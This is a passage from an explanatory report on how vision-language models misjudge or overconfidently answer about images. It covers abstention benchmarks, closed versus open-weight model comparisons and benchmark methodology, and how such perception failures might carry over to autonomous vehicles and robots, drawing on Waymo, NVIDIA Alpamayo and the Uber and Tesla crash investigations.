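Ignoring low-confidence answers would still let through some of the worst mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which three open-weight models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence. For instance, they denied that a visible object was there or misread its color. Removing the relevant part of the picture hardly changed their answers. Any confidence threshold low enough to accept ordinary answers would have accepted these too. The examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they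 don't indicate how common it is.

### Declining to answer

A model with a poor view can also abstain, which means declining to answer and ideally explaining what it can't see. He and Chen (2026) tested this in *From Knowing to Abstaining* with ordinary, undamaged photographs. Half of their 300 questions can't be answered from the picture, usually because the object is too small, hidden or outside the frame.

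The model was first asked each question normally. It was then asked, yes or no, whether the picture contained enough information to answer the question.

| Model | Abstained when asked normally | Recognized an unanswerable question when asked to judge | Accepted an answerable question when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
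| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 74.2% |

When asked the unanswerable questions normally, the three closed models abstained on an average of 16.3% of them and the eight open-weight models on 11.4%. When asked to judge whether the questions could be answered, they recognized 94.9% and 78.0% as unanswerable. DriveBench found a similar pattern with older models and artificially damaged images, where models mentioned the damage mainly when asked. The closed models here are their developers' smaller ones, so larger models might do better, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described pictures that nobody had sent.

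Asking the model to judge every picture first would therefore catch most of the unanswerable questions, but it would also reject some that the model could have answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 62% of its answerable questions, and GPT-5.4 mini rejected 10%. When most pictures are good, even a 10% rate produces many mistaken refusals. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, GPT-5.4 mini would catch about 45 of them and reject about 94 of the other 950, so two thirds of its refusals would be mistaken.

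The test's normal prompt asked for a concise answer, which may discourage a model from explaining that it can't see. Qwen3.6-27B checked the unanswerable questions before they went into the benchmark, which probably helped it judge them later. A human expert confirmed 93 of 100 labels, so most of them are sound.

A model seems to hold the information that a question is unanswerable even when it answers anyway. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and Chen found a direction in the internal state that separated answerable from unanswerable questions while the model was judging whether they could be answered. The same direction separated them with an AUROC of 90% while the model was answering normally. They suspect that this signal has little effect on what the model writes because training rewards answering.

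*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) found the same pattern in video. It uses 1,404 generated pairs of physics scenes in which one change, such as an object blocking the view, makes the outcome impossible to determine. A model scores well only if it answers the clear version correctly and abstains on the other. The best of 16 models scored 0.292. Simple probes could predict from the models' internal states whether a question was answerable, with an AUROC of up to 91%. Pushing the internal state along a single direction made a model abstain more or less often, so the signal can affect the answer. Models were also about four times as likely to detect an impossibility in the text as missing evidence in the picture.

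He and Chen used the signal to train two small Qwen models to decide whether to answer before writing anything else. On their own benchmark, the share of questions that the 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered or declined rose from 57% to 86%, with almost no loss on ordinary picture questions. On two benchmarks made by other teams, it rose only from 53% to 57% and from 51% to 55%, where guessing would get about 50%. The model may have learned to recognize the kinds of gap in its training photographs rather than missing evidence in general. It could still answer confidently when the view is poor in a new way, such as from glare on a windshield.

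## How do closed and open-weight models compare?

He and Chen could train two Qwen models to decline questions because anyone can download and change the weights. They also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, which only Google could retrain. The ability to retrain a model is less useful if open-weight models perform much worse than closed ones on visual tasks. Closed models usually score highest on vision tests, but how far they lead, and occasionally whether they lead at all, depends on how the testers set up the comparison.

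### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses models released at about the same time and runs each the same number of times, with the same images, resolution, prompt, tools and reasoning budget. Preferably, a team with no stake in the result does all the testing.

In each row of the table below, changing one condition reverses a ranking. The first two rows use PerceptionBench, a test of ten basic visual skills. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reprint its leaderboard as of 21 September 2026 and add their own results for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, which they trained to crop parts of a picture for a closer look. The next two rows come from the ActiveVision puzzles, and the last gives precision for hazards from Indukuri and colleagues' study.

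| What changed | One comparison | The other comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the closed model | Kimi K3 (open-weight) 58.5%, GPT-5.5 55.8% | Kimi K3 58.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.7% |
| Size of the crops | At original size: trained Qwen 52.2%, Claude Fable 5 57.2% | Enlarged: trained Qwen 59.7%, Claude Fable 5 57.2% |
| Tools | None: GPT-5.5 9 of 85, Claude Fable 5 3 of 85 | Code: GPT-5.5 32 of 85, Claude Fable 5 43 of 85 |
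| GPT-5.5's reasoning | Off: GPT-5.5 2 of 85, Claude Fable 5 3 of 85 | Highest: GPT-5.5 9 of 85, Claude Fable 5 3 of 85 |
| Prompt | Instructions only: Ministral 14B 0.68, Mistral Large 0.62 | Step by step: Ministral 14B 0.60, Mistral Large 0.66 |

Enlarging a crop raised the trained Qwen model's score by 7.5 points, even though it adds no information about the scene. Some of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, which is another reason to give a ranking little weight.

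The number of runs matters when a test counts a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose one model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 30% chance on every question. With one attempt per question, they score 60% and 30%. With three attempts, where one correct answer is enough, the first still scores 60%, but the second scores 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Someone who asks a chatbot about a smoking pan will probably ask only once, so the one-attempt score is more relevant to them.

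Whoever runs the test chooses all these settings and the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 99.9% with software that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

Sometimes the models being compared have no common setting. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents in computational biology, ran 13 models at maximum effort. This meant a setting called "max" for some, "high" or "extra-high" for others, and a budget of 63,999 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper lists these settings and the companies that hosted the two open-weight models, so readers can judge how fair the comparison was.

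### HumanSightBench

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for eight models on 2,876 short-answer questions about pictures. The questions cover 21 skills in seven groups, including counting objects, following lines, recognizing mirror images and reading text.

Each question entered the benchmark only after three adults had independently answered it correctly within a minute. People therefore score 100% by construction, but this isn't a human baseline in the usual sense because we don't know how often a new group of people would make mistakes. One published question asks how many rings have exactly the same color as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. That's hard to reconcile with the one-minute limit and a rule against long manual counts.

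Su and colleagues removed questions that could be answered without the picture, then removed those that were too easy for models. Each model answered the remaining questions three times, and a question counted as solved if at least one answer was right. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded the answers.

The table gives the percentage of questions solved, with the models labeled closed or open as Su and colleagues labeled them.

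| Model | Label and picture size | All | Counting | Tracking lines and outlines | Orientation and mirroring | Reading text | Shapes and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed, original | 65.6 | 27.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 58.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Closed, resized | 63.9 | 22.9 | 57.6 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 73.1 |
| Seed-Evolving | Closed, resized | 58.4 | 26.0 | 53.4 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 70.8 |
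| GLM-5.3-Flash | Closed, original | 46.2 | 15.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open, original | 42.2 | 13.0 | 32.2 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed, original | 37.2 | 10.7 | 29.7 | 33.1 | 28.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Open, resized | 32.4 | 8.4 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 39.2 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | Open, original | 24.0 | 4.6 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 23.1 |

Every model counted poorly, as models did on BabyVision. Closed and open-weight models also made some identical mistakes. In one picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra, Seed-Evolving, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 each read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts.

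The best model labeled closed leads the best one labeled open by 23.4 points, but the labels may be unreliable. TechNode reports that the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which is labeled closed, can be downloaded. If so, it is the best open-weight model here, and the gap is 19.4 points.

Qwen 3.8 Max is harder to classify as open or closed. Alibaba (2026) announced in August that it would release the weights, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that it did so within a week. However, Qwen's download page lists vision input among the additional features of the hosted version, so the public weights may not accept images. If they do, GPT-6 Astra leads the best open-weight model by only 1.7 points on this benchmark, but otherwise closed models have a huge lead.

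Even the 1.7-point difference is uncertain, because Qwen received resized pictures and GPT-6 Astra received the originals. No model was tested both ways, so the effect of resizing on the scores is unknown.

The scores also count a success in any of three attempts, which makes them look better than single-attempt scores would. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, but its average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from about 22%, if it succeeded only once on each item it got credit for, to 65.6%, if it succeeded all three times.

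GPT-5.6 Sol's result is the strangest. It scored five points below Kimi K2.6, an older open-weight model, but was about 17 points ahead of it on the PerceptionBench leaderboard (59.7% to 42.6%).

The mix of questions partly explains Kimi's higher overall score. Of HumanSightBench's 2,876 questions, 1,318 involve reading text, and Kimi did much better on those than GPT-5.6 Sol, the closed model. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 44% and Kimi about 38%. Reading helps with some hazards, such as a labeled chemical bottle, but not with telling whether a towel is touching a burner.

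Removing easy questions may also have affected the models' ranking. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the candidate questions correctly and their errors are independent. If the testers remove every question that one of them got right, that model scores zero on the rest, while the other still scores 70%. Su and colleagues don't name the models they used for this step, so it isn't clear which models it put at a disadvantage. DriveBench has a similar problem because its developers selected items partly by what GPT-4o could answer.

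Su and colleagues don't report the models' reasoning settings either, and a low setting could explain some of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. They also weren't entirely neutral, since they worked or interned at ByteDance's Seed team and Seed-Evolving carries that team's name. I see no sign that they favored it, but repeating the test independently would tell us more than analyzing these scores further.

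### The pattern in the hazard tests

HumanSightBench doesn't test judgments of danger. Eight of the hazard studies tested both closed and open-weight models, and the table below compares a leading closed model with an open-weight model from each. The measures differ between studies, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
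| Manalu and colleagues (DashBench) | Dashcam events explained correctly | GPT-5, 46.5% | Qwen3-VL 235B, 25.9% | Closed |
| *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* | Hazardous images recognized | Gemini 3 Pro, 86% | Qwen3-VL 8B, 52% | Closed |
| Panpatil and colleagues (EgoSafetyBench) | Hazards caught on time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53.5% | Qwen3.5 4B, 42.5% | Closed |
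| Indukuri and colleagues | Precision / recall with four examples | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.82 / 0.88 | Ministral 14B, 0.75 / 0.83 | Closed |
| Yu and colleagues (TSHA) | Overall score | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80.6 | InternVL2.5 26B, 80.8 | Level |
| Xie and colleagues (DriveBench) | Questions about other road users, clear pictures | GPT-4o, 59.0% | Qwen2-VL 7B, 59.0% | Level |
| Choi and colleagues (VERI) | Pictures judged correctly | GPT-4o, 144 of 200 | InternVL3 8B, 149 of 200 | Level |
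| Pu and colleagues (HomeSafe-Bench) | Timing score | GPT-5.1, 21.1 | InternVL3.5 8B, 28.4 | Small open-weight |

The closed and open-weight models have similar overall scores but make different kinds of errors. On VERI, GPT-4o missed fewer emergencies than InternVL3 8B but raised more false alarms, so it is the better choice when a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm, even though its overall score is slightly lower.

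InternVL3.5 8B scored highest on HomeSafe-Bench under a scoring rule that treats a premature warning as no worse than no warning. Closed models also vary in skill. In the laboratory study, the open-weight Qwen3-VL 8B trailed Gemini 3 Pro by a wide margin but beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both precision and recall.

In the rows where closed and open-weight models are level, the closed models all date from 2025 or earlier. In the rows where closed models lead, they are mostly newer, which could mean that closed models have since pulled ahead at recognizing hazards. But in three of those four rows, the open-weight model has 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the lead may be partly due to model size.

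### Size is a separate question

Open-weight models can be large. Qwen 3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, and GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion but uses only 18 billion at a time. Closed models also come in cheaper versions, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. Developers of closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, so a tester can't pair a closed model with an open-weight one of equal size.

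Comparisons among open-weight models give some idea of how size affects performance. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model did much better than the smaller one on TSHA, but the InternVL3 models didn't improve steadily with size on VERI.

DashBench gives the best evidence that size alone doesn't determine performance. Qwen3-VL 235B is about 30 times as large as MiniCPM4.5 8B but scored less than 9 points higher at explaining events, and GPT-5 scored more than 20 points higher than Qwen3-VL. GPT-5 may be larger still, but better training data or more reasoning could also explain its lead. Developers of closed models tend to have more money for all three, but keeping the weights secret doesn't itself improve a model's vision.

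A smaller open-weight model can come close to a leading closed one. On PerceptionBench, Yao and colleagues measured 46.6% for Qwen3.8-27B before training it further, while Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 47% on the leaderboard. The two scores come from separate evaluations, so they don't establish which model is better.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates the gap in general ability using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

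The lag in months is how long it takes an open-weight model to match a score that a closed model has already reached. For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had already reached 153.5 in November 2025, so on these figures Kimi was at least five months behind, slightly more than the average lag.

The average lag of four months may understate the gap in vision, because an average over many benchmarks can hide a larger gap in one skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. If progress was steady, a seven-month lag corresponds to a large difference in score, about 36 percentage points. However, the sample was narrow,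 with 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture being assembled.

Open-weight models will also lag behind closed ones for longer in vision than in text if a developer releases text-only weights and keeps vision for its hosted product, which is the problem with Qwen 3.8 Max.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests and private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where bugs can lower the scores.

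All these estimates are for the best open-weight models, which are often far too large for a camera or a household robot. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year. The lag for models that run on such a card is therefore probably longer than four months. None of these figures measures hazard recognition.

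### What the scores leave out

A developer can change a closed model, or the software around it, without changing the product's name. In Epoch AI's table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 and the June 2023 version scores 121.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the later version wasn't necessarily worse, but a reported test of "GPT-4" could have used either. Developers often let programmers choose a dated version, which helps until they shut that version down. Users of a consumer app may not know which version answered them, or whether the app now shrinks their pictures more than it used to.

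With an open-weight model, an operator can keep the exact file that passed a safety test and use it for years. This works fully only if the operator also controls the computer running the model. *BixBench3* tested the open-weight GLM 5.2 through a service that used five hosting companies, any of which could have configured it differently.

Open weights also let researchers look for the cause of an error, as Zhou and El-Shangiti and colleagues did when they probed their models' internal states. A closed model's interface usually returns little more than the answer, so an outsider can measure how often the model misses a hazard but can't check whether the information was lost in the image encoder or later.

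Retraining can address a model's weakness. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to crop and enlarge parts of pictures, which raised its PerceptionBench score from 46.6% to 59.7%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. They used only pictures of computer screens and left the image encoder unchanged, so the model seems to have learned to make better use of what the encoder already gave it.

But retraining can also make a model worse in some areas. After the first of two training stages, the same model's overall score had risen, but its score on questions that test for hallucination had fallen from 41.0% to 33.2%. The hallucination score recovered to 43.9% after the second stage. An operator who stopped after the first stage and looked only at the overall score would have missed the drop.

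An open-weight model can also run on a robot or on a computer in the building. It then keeps working when the internet connection fails, and photographs of someone's kitchen don't have to leave the house. But the model has to fit the available hardware, which often means using a smaller and less capable one.

Closed models are usually more capable than open-weight ones, and they also have practical advantages. A small company can use one without buying computers or hiring people to maintain it. If the developer discovers that the model overlooks gas burners, it can fix the fault for every user at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but old copies stay in use until each operator replaces them, and some never will. However, a faulty update to a closed model reaches everyone just as quickly, including people whose own tests had shown that the previous version worked.

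## What do chatbot failures tell us about perception in vehicles and robots?

Nearly all the models in these tests, closed and open-weight, only had to answer questions, whereas a vehicle or robot has to move and usually has more information than a photograph provides. How much we can learn about a car from a chatbot's mistakes depends on which parts the two systems share.

### From sensors to a predicted path

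Many automated vehicles carry three types of sensor. Cameras record color and text, so they can distinguish a red light from a green one. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × time until the echo / 2

A lidar echo that returns after 0.2 millionths of a second means that something is 30 meters away. Radar measures distance in much the same way with radio waves. It can also measure speed directly, because movement toward the sensor changes the frequency of the echo. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post by the robotaxi company, radar also works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras.

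In a conventional perception system, separate programs process these measurements in steps. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the curb ahead of a car moving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second.

The first step is detection, in which a neural network draws a box around each object and assigns it a category from a fixed list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car.

Fusion then combines the sensors. If the camera data put the pedestrian 24 meters away with a typical error of 3 meters, and the radar data put her 21 meters away with a typical error of 1 meter, a standard method weights each estimate by 1 / error²:

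distance = (24/3² + 21/1²) / (1/3² + 1/1²) = 21.3 meters

The result is close to the radar's estimate because the radar is more precise here. (Some systems merge the raw data first and detect objects afterwards.)

Tracking links the pedestrian's box to her boxes from earlier moments. If she was 4 meters from the middle of the car's path half a second ago and is 3 meters from it now, she is approaching it at 2 meters per second. Prediction extends that movement and puts her in the middle of the path in 1.5 seconds. The car, 21.3 meters away and moving at 13.9 meters per second, will get there at about the same time, so it has to brake or steer.

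A chatbot that receives one photograph of the same street has to use the pedestrian's apparent size to estimate how far away she is, and it can't measure her speed. It also has no record of where she was, whereas a tracker can use her last position and speed to estimate where she is if she disappears behind a parked van for half a second.

But none of these steps checks whether a scene is dangerous. The system estimates where objects will be and plans a path that avoids them. This works for avoiding a pedestrian, but it can fail when the danger isn't a collision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire with a clear lane beside it. A human driver would turn around even though the lane is clear.

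### Where VLMs fit in

Waymo's main model includes a VLM for such cases. It runs alongside the Sensor Fusion Encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and their properties. The VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera data. For the burning vehicle, it could produce a signal that leads the car to choose another route. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path, which a separate program then checks.

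The company's reasons for this division are consistent with the benchmark results. Waymo reports that VLMs can interpret a police officer's hand signals but are "too slow for real-time control" and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter. The sensor-fusion part divides the scene into dozens of objects, while the VLM processes the scene as a whole.

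Waymo had earlier experimented with EMMA, a model much closer to a chatbot. It was built on Gemini and produced a driving path from camera images. Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) lists the model's limitations: it couldn't process long stretches of video, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed to run faster.

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, the VLM has a more central role. These are vision-language-action models, meaning VLMs that also output movements. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how one works:

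1. The model receives recent frames from several cameras and a record of the car's own motion.
2. A VLM called Cosmos-Reason writes a short explanation that links what is visible to a driving decision, such as yielding to someone on a crosswalk.
3. A second network, the action expert, produces a path for about the next six seconds.

The path consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration *a* and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. The speed *v* changes at each step by

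*v*₍next₎ = *v* + *a* × 0.1 s

and the car's direction and position follow from the speed and the curvature. Planning in this form rules out some impossible paths, such as a jump sideways. The whole process took 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 meters.

But customers' cars won't necessarily run the version that NVIDIA tested on the road. When it released Alpamayo 1 in January, NVIDIA (2026) said the models would serve as teachers from which developers would train smaller ones, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". This is called distillation, and Waymo uses it too. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA again recommends using the large model in the cloud and a distilled one in the car.

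VLMs also label training data. Alpamayo 2 Super can go through recorded drives and write down what caused each decision, which NVIDIA says can shorten the work from months to days. On about 8,000 of the company's own clips, its labels scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' labels, compared with 0.450 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 32B. (A model did the scoring, and the post reports exactly the same two scores for a test of answering questions, so one pair may be a copying error.)

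A chatbot's mistakes can affect a vehicle through its training labels, even if the chatbot never runs in the car. Some of the training labels for Alpamayo-R1 came from a general-purpose VLM such as Qwen3-VL, which also received information about the car's speed and maneuvers. If a labeling model regularly overlooks a type of hazard, a model trained on its labels may overlook it too.

Robots use some of the same technology. NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Reason on data from robotics, manufacturing and logistics as well as driving, so a weakness in it could affect both warehouse robots and cars. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 missed half of the unsafe moments in Panpatil and colleagues' test. That result is more relevant to robots than any chatbot's score, although the test used the model to watch for danger and not to control a robot.

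### The argument from chatbots to cars

The argument that chatbot failures are a warning about vehicles has four premises:

1. Chatbots often misjudge visible hazards.
2. Some vehicles use the same kind of model or learn from one.
3. Training the model for driving doesn't remove the causes of these mistakes.
4. Nothing else in the vehicle corrects the mistakes in time.

If all four are true, vehicles will misjudge visible hazards in the same way.

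The tests support the first premise, but many of the mistakes were false alarms. On VERI, most models recognized nearly all the emergencies but also misclassified many safe scenes as dangerous. A car with that fault would brake unnecessarily far more often than it would hit something. The second premise is true of Waymo and of anyone who builds on Alpamayo, though other companies may use VLMs differently or not at all.

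### What driving-specific training changes

The clearest similarity between chatbots and vehicles is the image encoder. By default, Alpamayo-R1 uses the encoder of the VLM it was built from. In the paper's example, a camera image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. GPT-4o used 765 tokens for the kitchen photograph.

At that image size, a person 1.7 meters tall and 50 meters away would be about 28 pixels tall, the height of one token, in a camera with a 30-degree field of view, and less than 10 pixels tall in one with a 120-degree view. Small details could therefore get lost for the same reason they do in a chatbot.

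Using fewer tokens makes a model faster, so developers have a reason to compress images further. *Alpamayo-R1* describes an alternative encoder that represents all the cameras together with 288 tokens, or about 41 per image on a car with seven cameras, and reports no major loss in driving performance. This may mean that driving doesn't require much visual detail, or that the lost details matter only in rare situations, which a test made up mostly of ordinary traffic could miss.

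Language priors could carry over too, because Alpamayo writes its explanation before it produces a path. If the road is wrongly described as clear in the explanation, the path may reflect that error. It need not, because the action expert doesn't rely on the text alone. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access at every layer to the VLM's internal representation of both the images and the text.

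NVIDIA also tried to remove some of these priors from the training data. The company found that explanations in existing driving datasets were often vague, such as telling the driver to be cautious without naming an action. Others gave irrelevant reasons, such as sunny weather, or referred to events from later in the video. Annotators for NVIDIA's own dataset chose decisions from a fixed list and could give only reasons that were visible before the decision. This should discourage the general advice that small models gave about hidden dangers in Liu and colleagues' test. Contrastive pairs of camera images, such as the same lane open and closed, would test this directly.

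Training on driving data clearly helps models locate objects in driving scenes. NVIDIA used its own questions about such scenes to measure how well the boxes a model drew around objects overlapped with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Alpamayo 2 Super, which was trained on driving data, scored 0.71, and Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.17. A chatbot's trouble with locating objects is therefore weak evidence about a model trained to locate them on roads.

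The benefit doesn't extend to everything. On NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about driving, GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super 0.433. NVIDIA nevertheless states in its announcement that Alpamayo ranks first on all the driving benchmarks the company evaluated. Mammen and colleagues found a similar pattern for Alpamayo 1.5, which did best on objects and worst on the theory test.

A general-purpose model may even have an advantage with rare events. Driving data contain few burning vehicles, but the internet has many pictures and descriptions of them. *A First Look At Employing Large Multimodal Models Against Autonomous Vehicle Attacks* (Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2024) tested this with traffic signs. The researchers used an image generator to make fake signs with the wrong shape, color, text or pattern that might fool a car into stopping. GPT-4V and Google's Bard recognized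 most of them as fakes, and did better than four networks trained to recognize traffic signs.

The comparison put the specialists at a disadvantage. The team kept only fakes that had already fooled one of the four specialist networks, so that network was bound to do badly. The chatbots were also asked directly whether each sign was real, while the specialists' usual job is to decide which sign it is. On ordinary signs, the best specialists were nearly perfect and clearly beat GPT-4V. GPT-4V also took several seconds per picture, and its accuracy fell once the sign was more than a few meters away, so a car in traffic would have passed the sign before the answer arrived. Still, the results on fakes show that a narrow model can make mistakes that a broad one avoids. Aldeen and colleagues suggest using the broad model to check the narrow one, somewhat as Waymo uses its VLM.

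*Alpamayo-R1* offers some evidence that this breadth helps with driving itself. The version that wrote explanations as well as producing paths planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only produced paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA ran these tests itself. The results suggest that the VLM prevented more mistakes than it caused, but they don't show that it stopped making chatbot-like mistakes.

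### Whether anything else would catch the mistake

A vehicle with lidar doesn't need its VLM to judge distances. In Zhou's experiment, two models could hardly tell whether a worker was close enough for an excavator to hit. A lidar sensor on the excavator would measure the gap to within centimeters. But Alpamayo uses only cameras, so a car that relied entirely on it wouldn't have that measurement.

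A high frame rate helps less than one might expect, because a model's errors tend to recur, as the false alarms did within Panpatil and colleagues' videos. If a model misses a pedestrian because the sun is shining into the camera, it will probably miss her in the next frames too.

Redundancy works better with different kinds of sensors because they tend to fail for different reasons. Glare that blinds a camera has no effect on radar. Waymo also has a validation layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that the company's vehicles drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver through the end of 2025. They had 82 to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. These are the company's figures for the whole system, so they are weak evidence of how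 reliable the VLM is, but they are a good reason to doubt that every mistake by a component causes a crash.

Other sensors offer the least protection in the scenes that the VLM is there to interpret. Lidar can confirm that there is a truck ahead, and radar can confirm that it has stopped, but neither can confirm that it is on fire or that the man beside it is waving traffic back. If the VLM misreads such a scene, the other sensors may all indicate that the lane is clear.

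The table sorts the main chatbot failures by how likely they are to occur in a vehicle. The judgments are rough and depend on the vehicle's design.

| Failure in chatbots | Likely to transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing objects but missing what their arrangement means | Likely | Distance sensors can't measure meaning |
| Staying confident when the view is poor | Likely with cameras only | Nothing else reveals what the camera missed |
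| Overlooking a type of hazard when labeling | Likely without human checks | The trained model learns from the labels |
| Misjudging how far apart things are | Unlikely with lidar or radar | The sensors measure distance |
| Describing a picture that never arrived | Unlikely | Ordinary software can check that frames are arriving |
| Changing the answer with the wording of the question | Unlikely | The developer can fix the prompt |
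| Losing small or tangled details | Unknown | Encoders are similar, but cars have several views and rarely need to trace a rope |
| Expecting the usual thing | Unknown | Driving data could weaken this habit or add new expectations |
| Mistaking harmless scenes for dangerous ones | Unknown | Long hours of uneventful driving should help, but rare scenes remain rare |

A household robot could match the less favorable column in several of these rows. A cheap one may have only cameras, and homes vary more than traffic lanes do.

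### Perception failures on real roads

Official documents on crashes and recalls show how perception fails in practice. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

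At 45 mph, the car was then about 110 meters from her, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in roughly 30 meters. But the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains. It alternated between labeling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. When it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle, it assumed she was traveling in the next lane in the same direction as the car. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 24 meters away.

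Even then, braking hard would have greatly reduced the impact speed. Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking when it could no longer avoid a crash, leaving the response to the human operator, and had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

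The perception failure resembles the miscounts in CounterCount, where models tended to report the usual number of parts. Uber's system detected a person away from a crosswalk, but its software in effect made no allowance for pedestrians there. The causes differ, because engineers had built the assumption about crosswalks into the software, while a chatbot learns its expectations from training data. Chatbots that accept images also came years later, so the two can't have shared a faulty component, and conventional systems can fail in this way without a VLM.

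A closer parallel comes from a current investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. FSD includes software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded its investigation of that software after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system didn't detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

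Similarly, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence apparently didn't fall when Mammen and colleagues added glare to its pictures. We can compare only the behavior, because NHTSA's documents don't explain the failure at the level of the neural network. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

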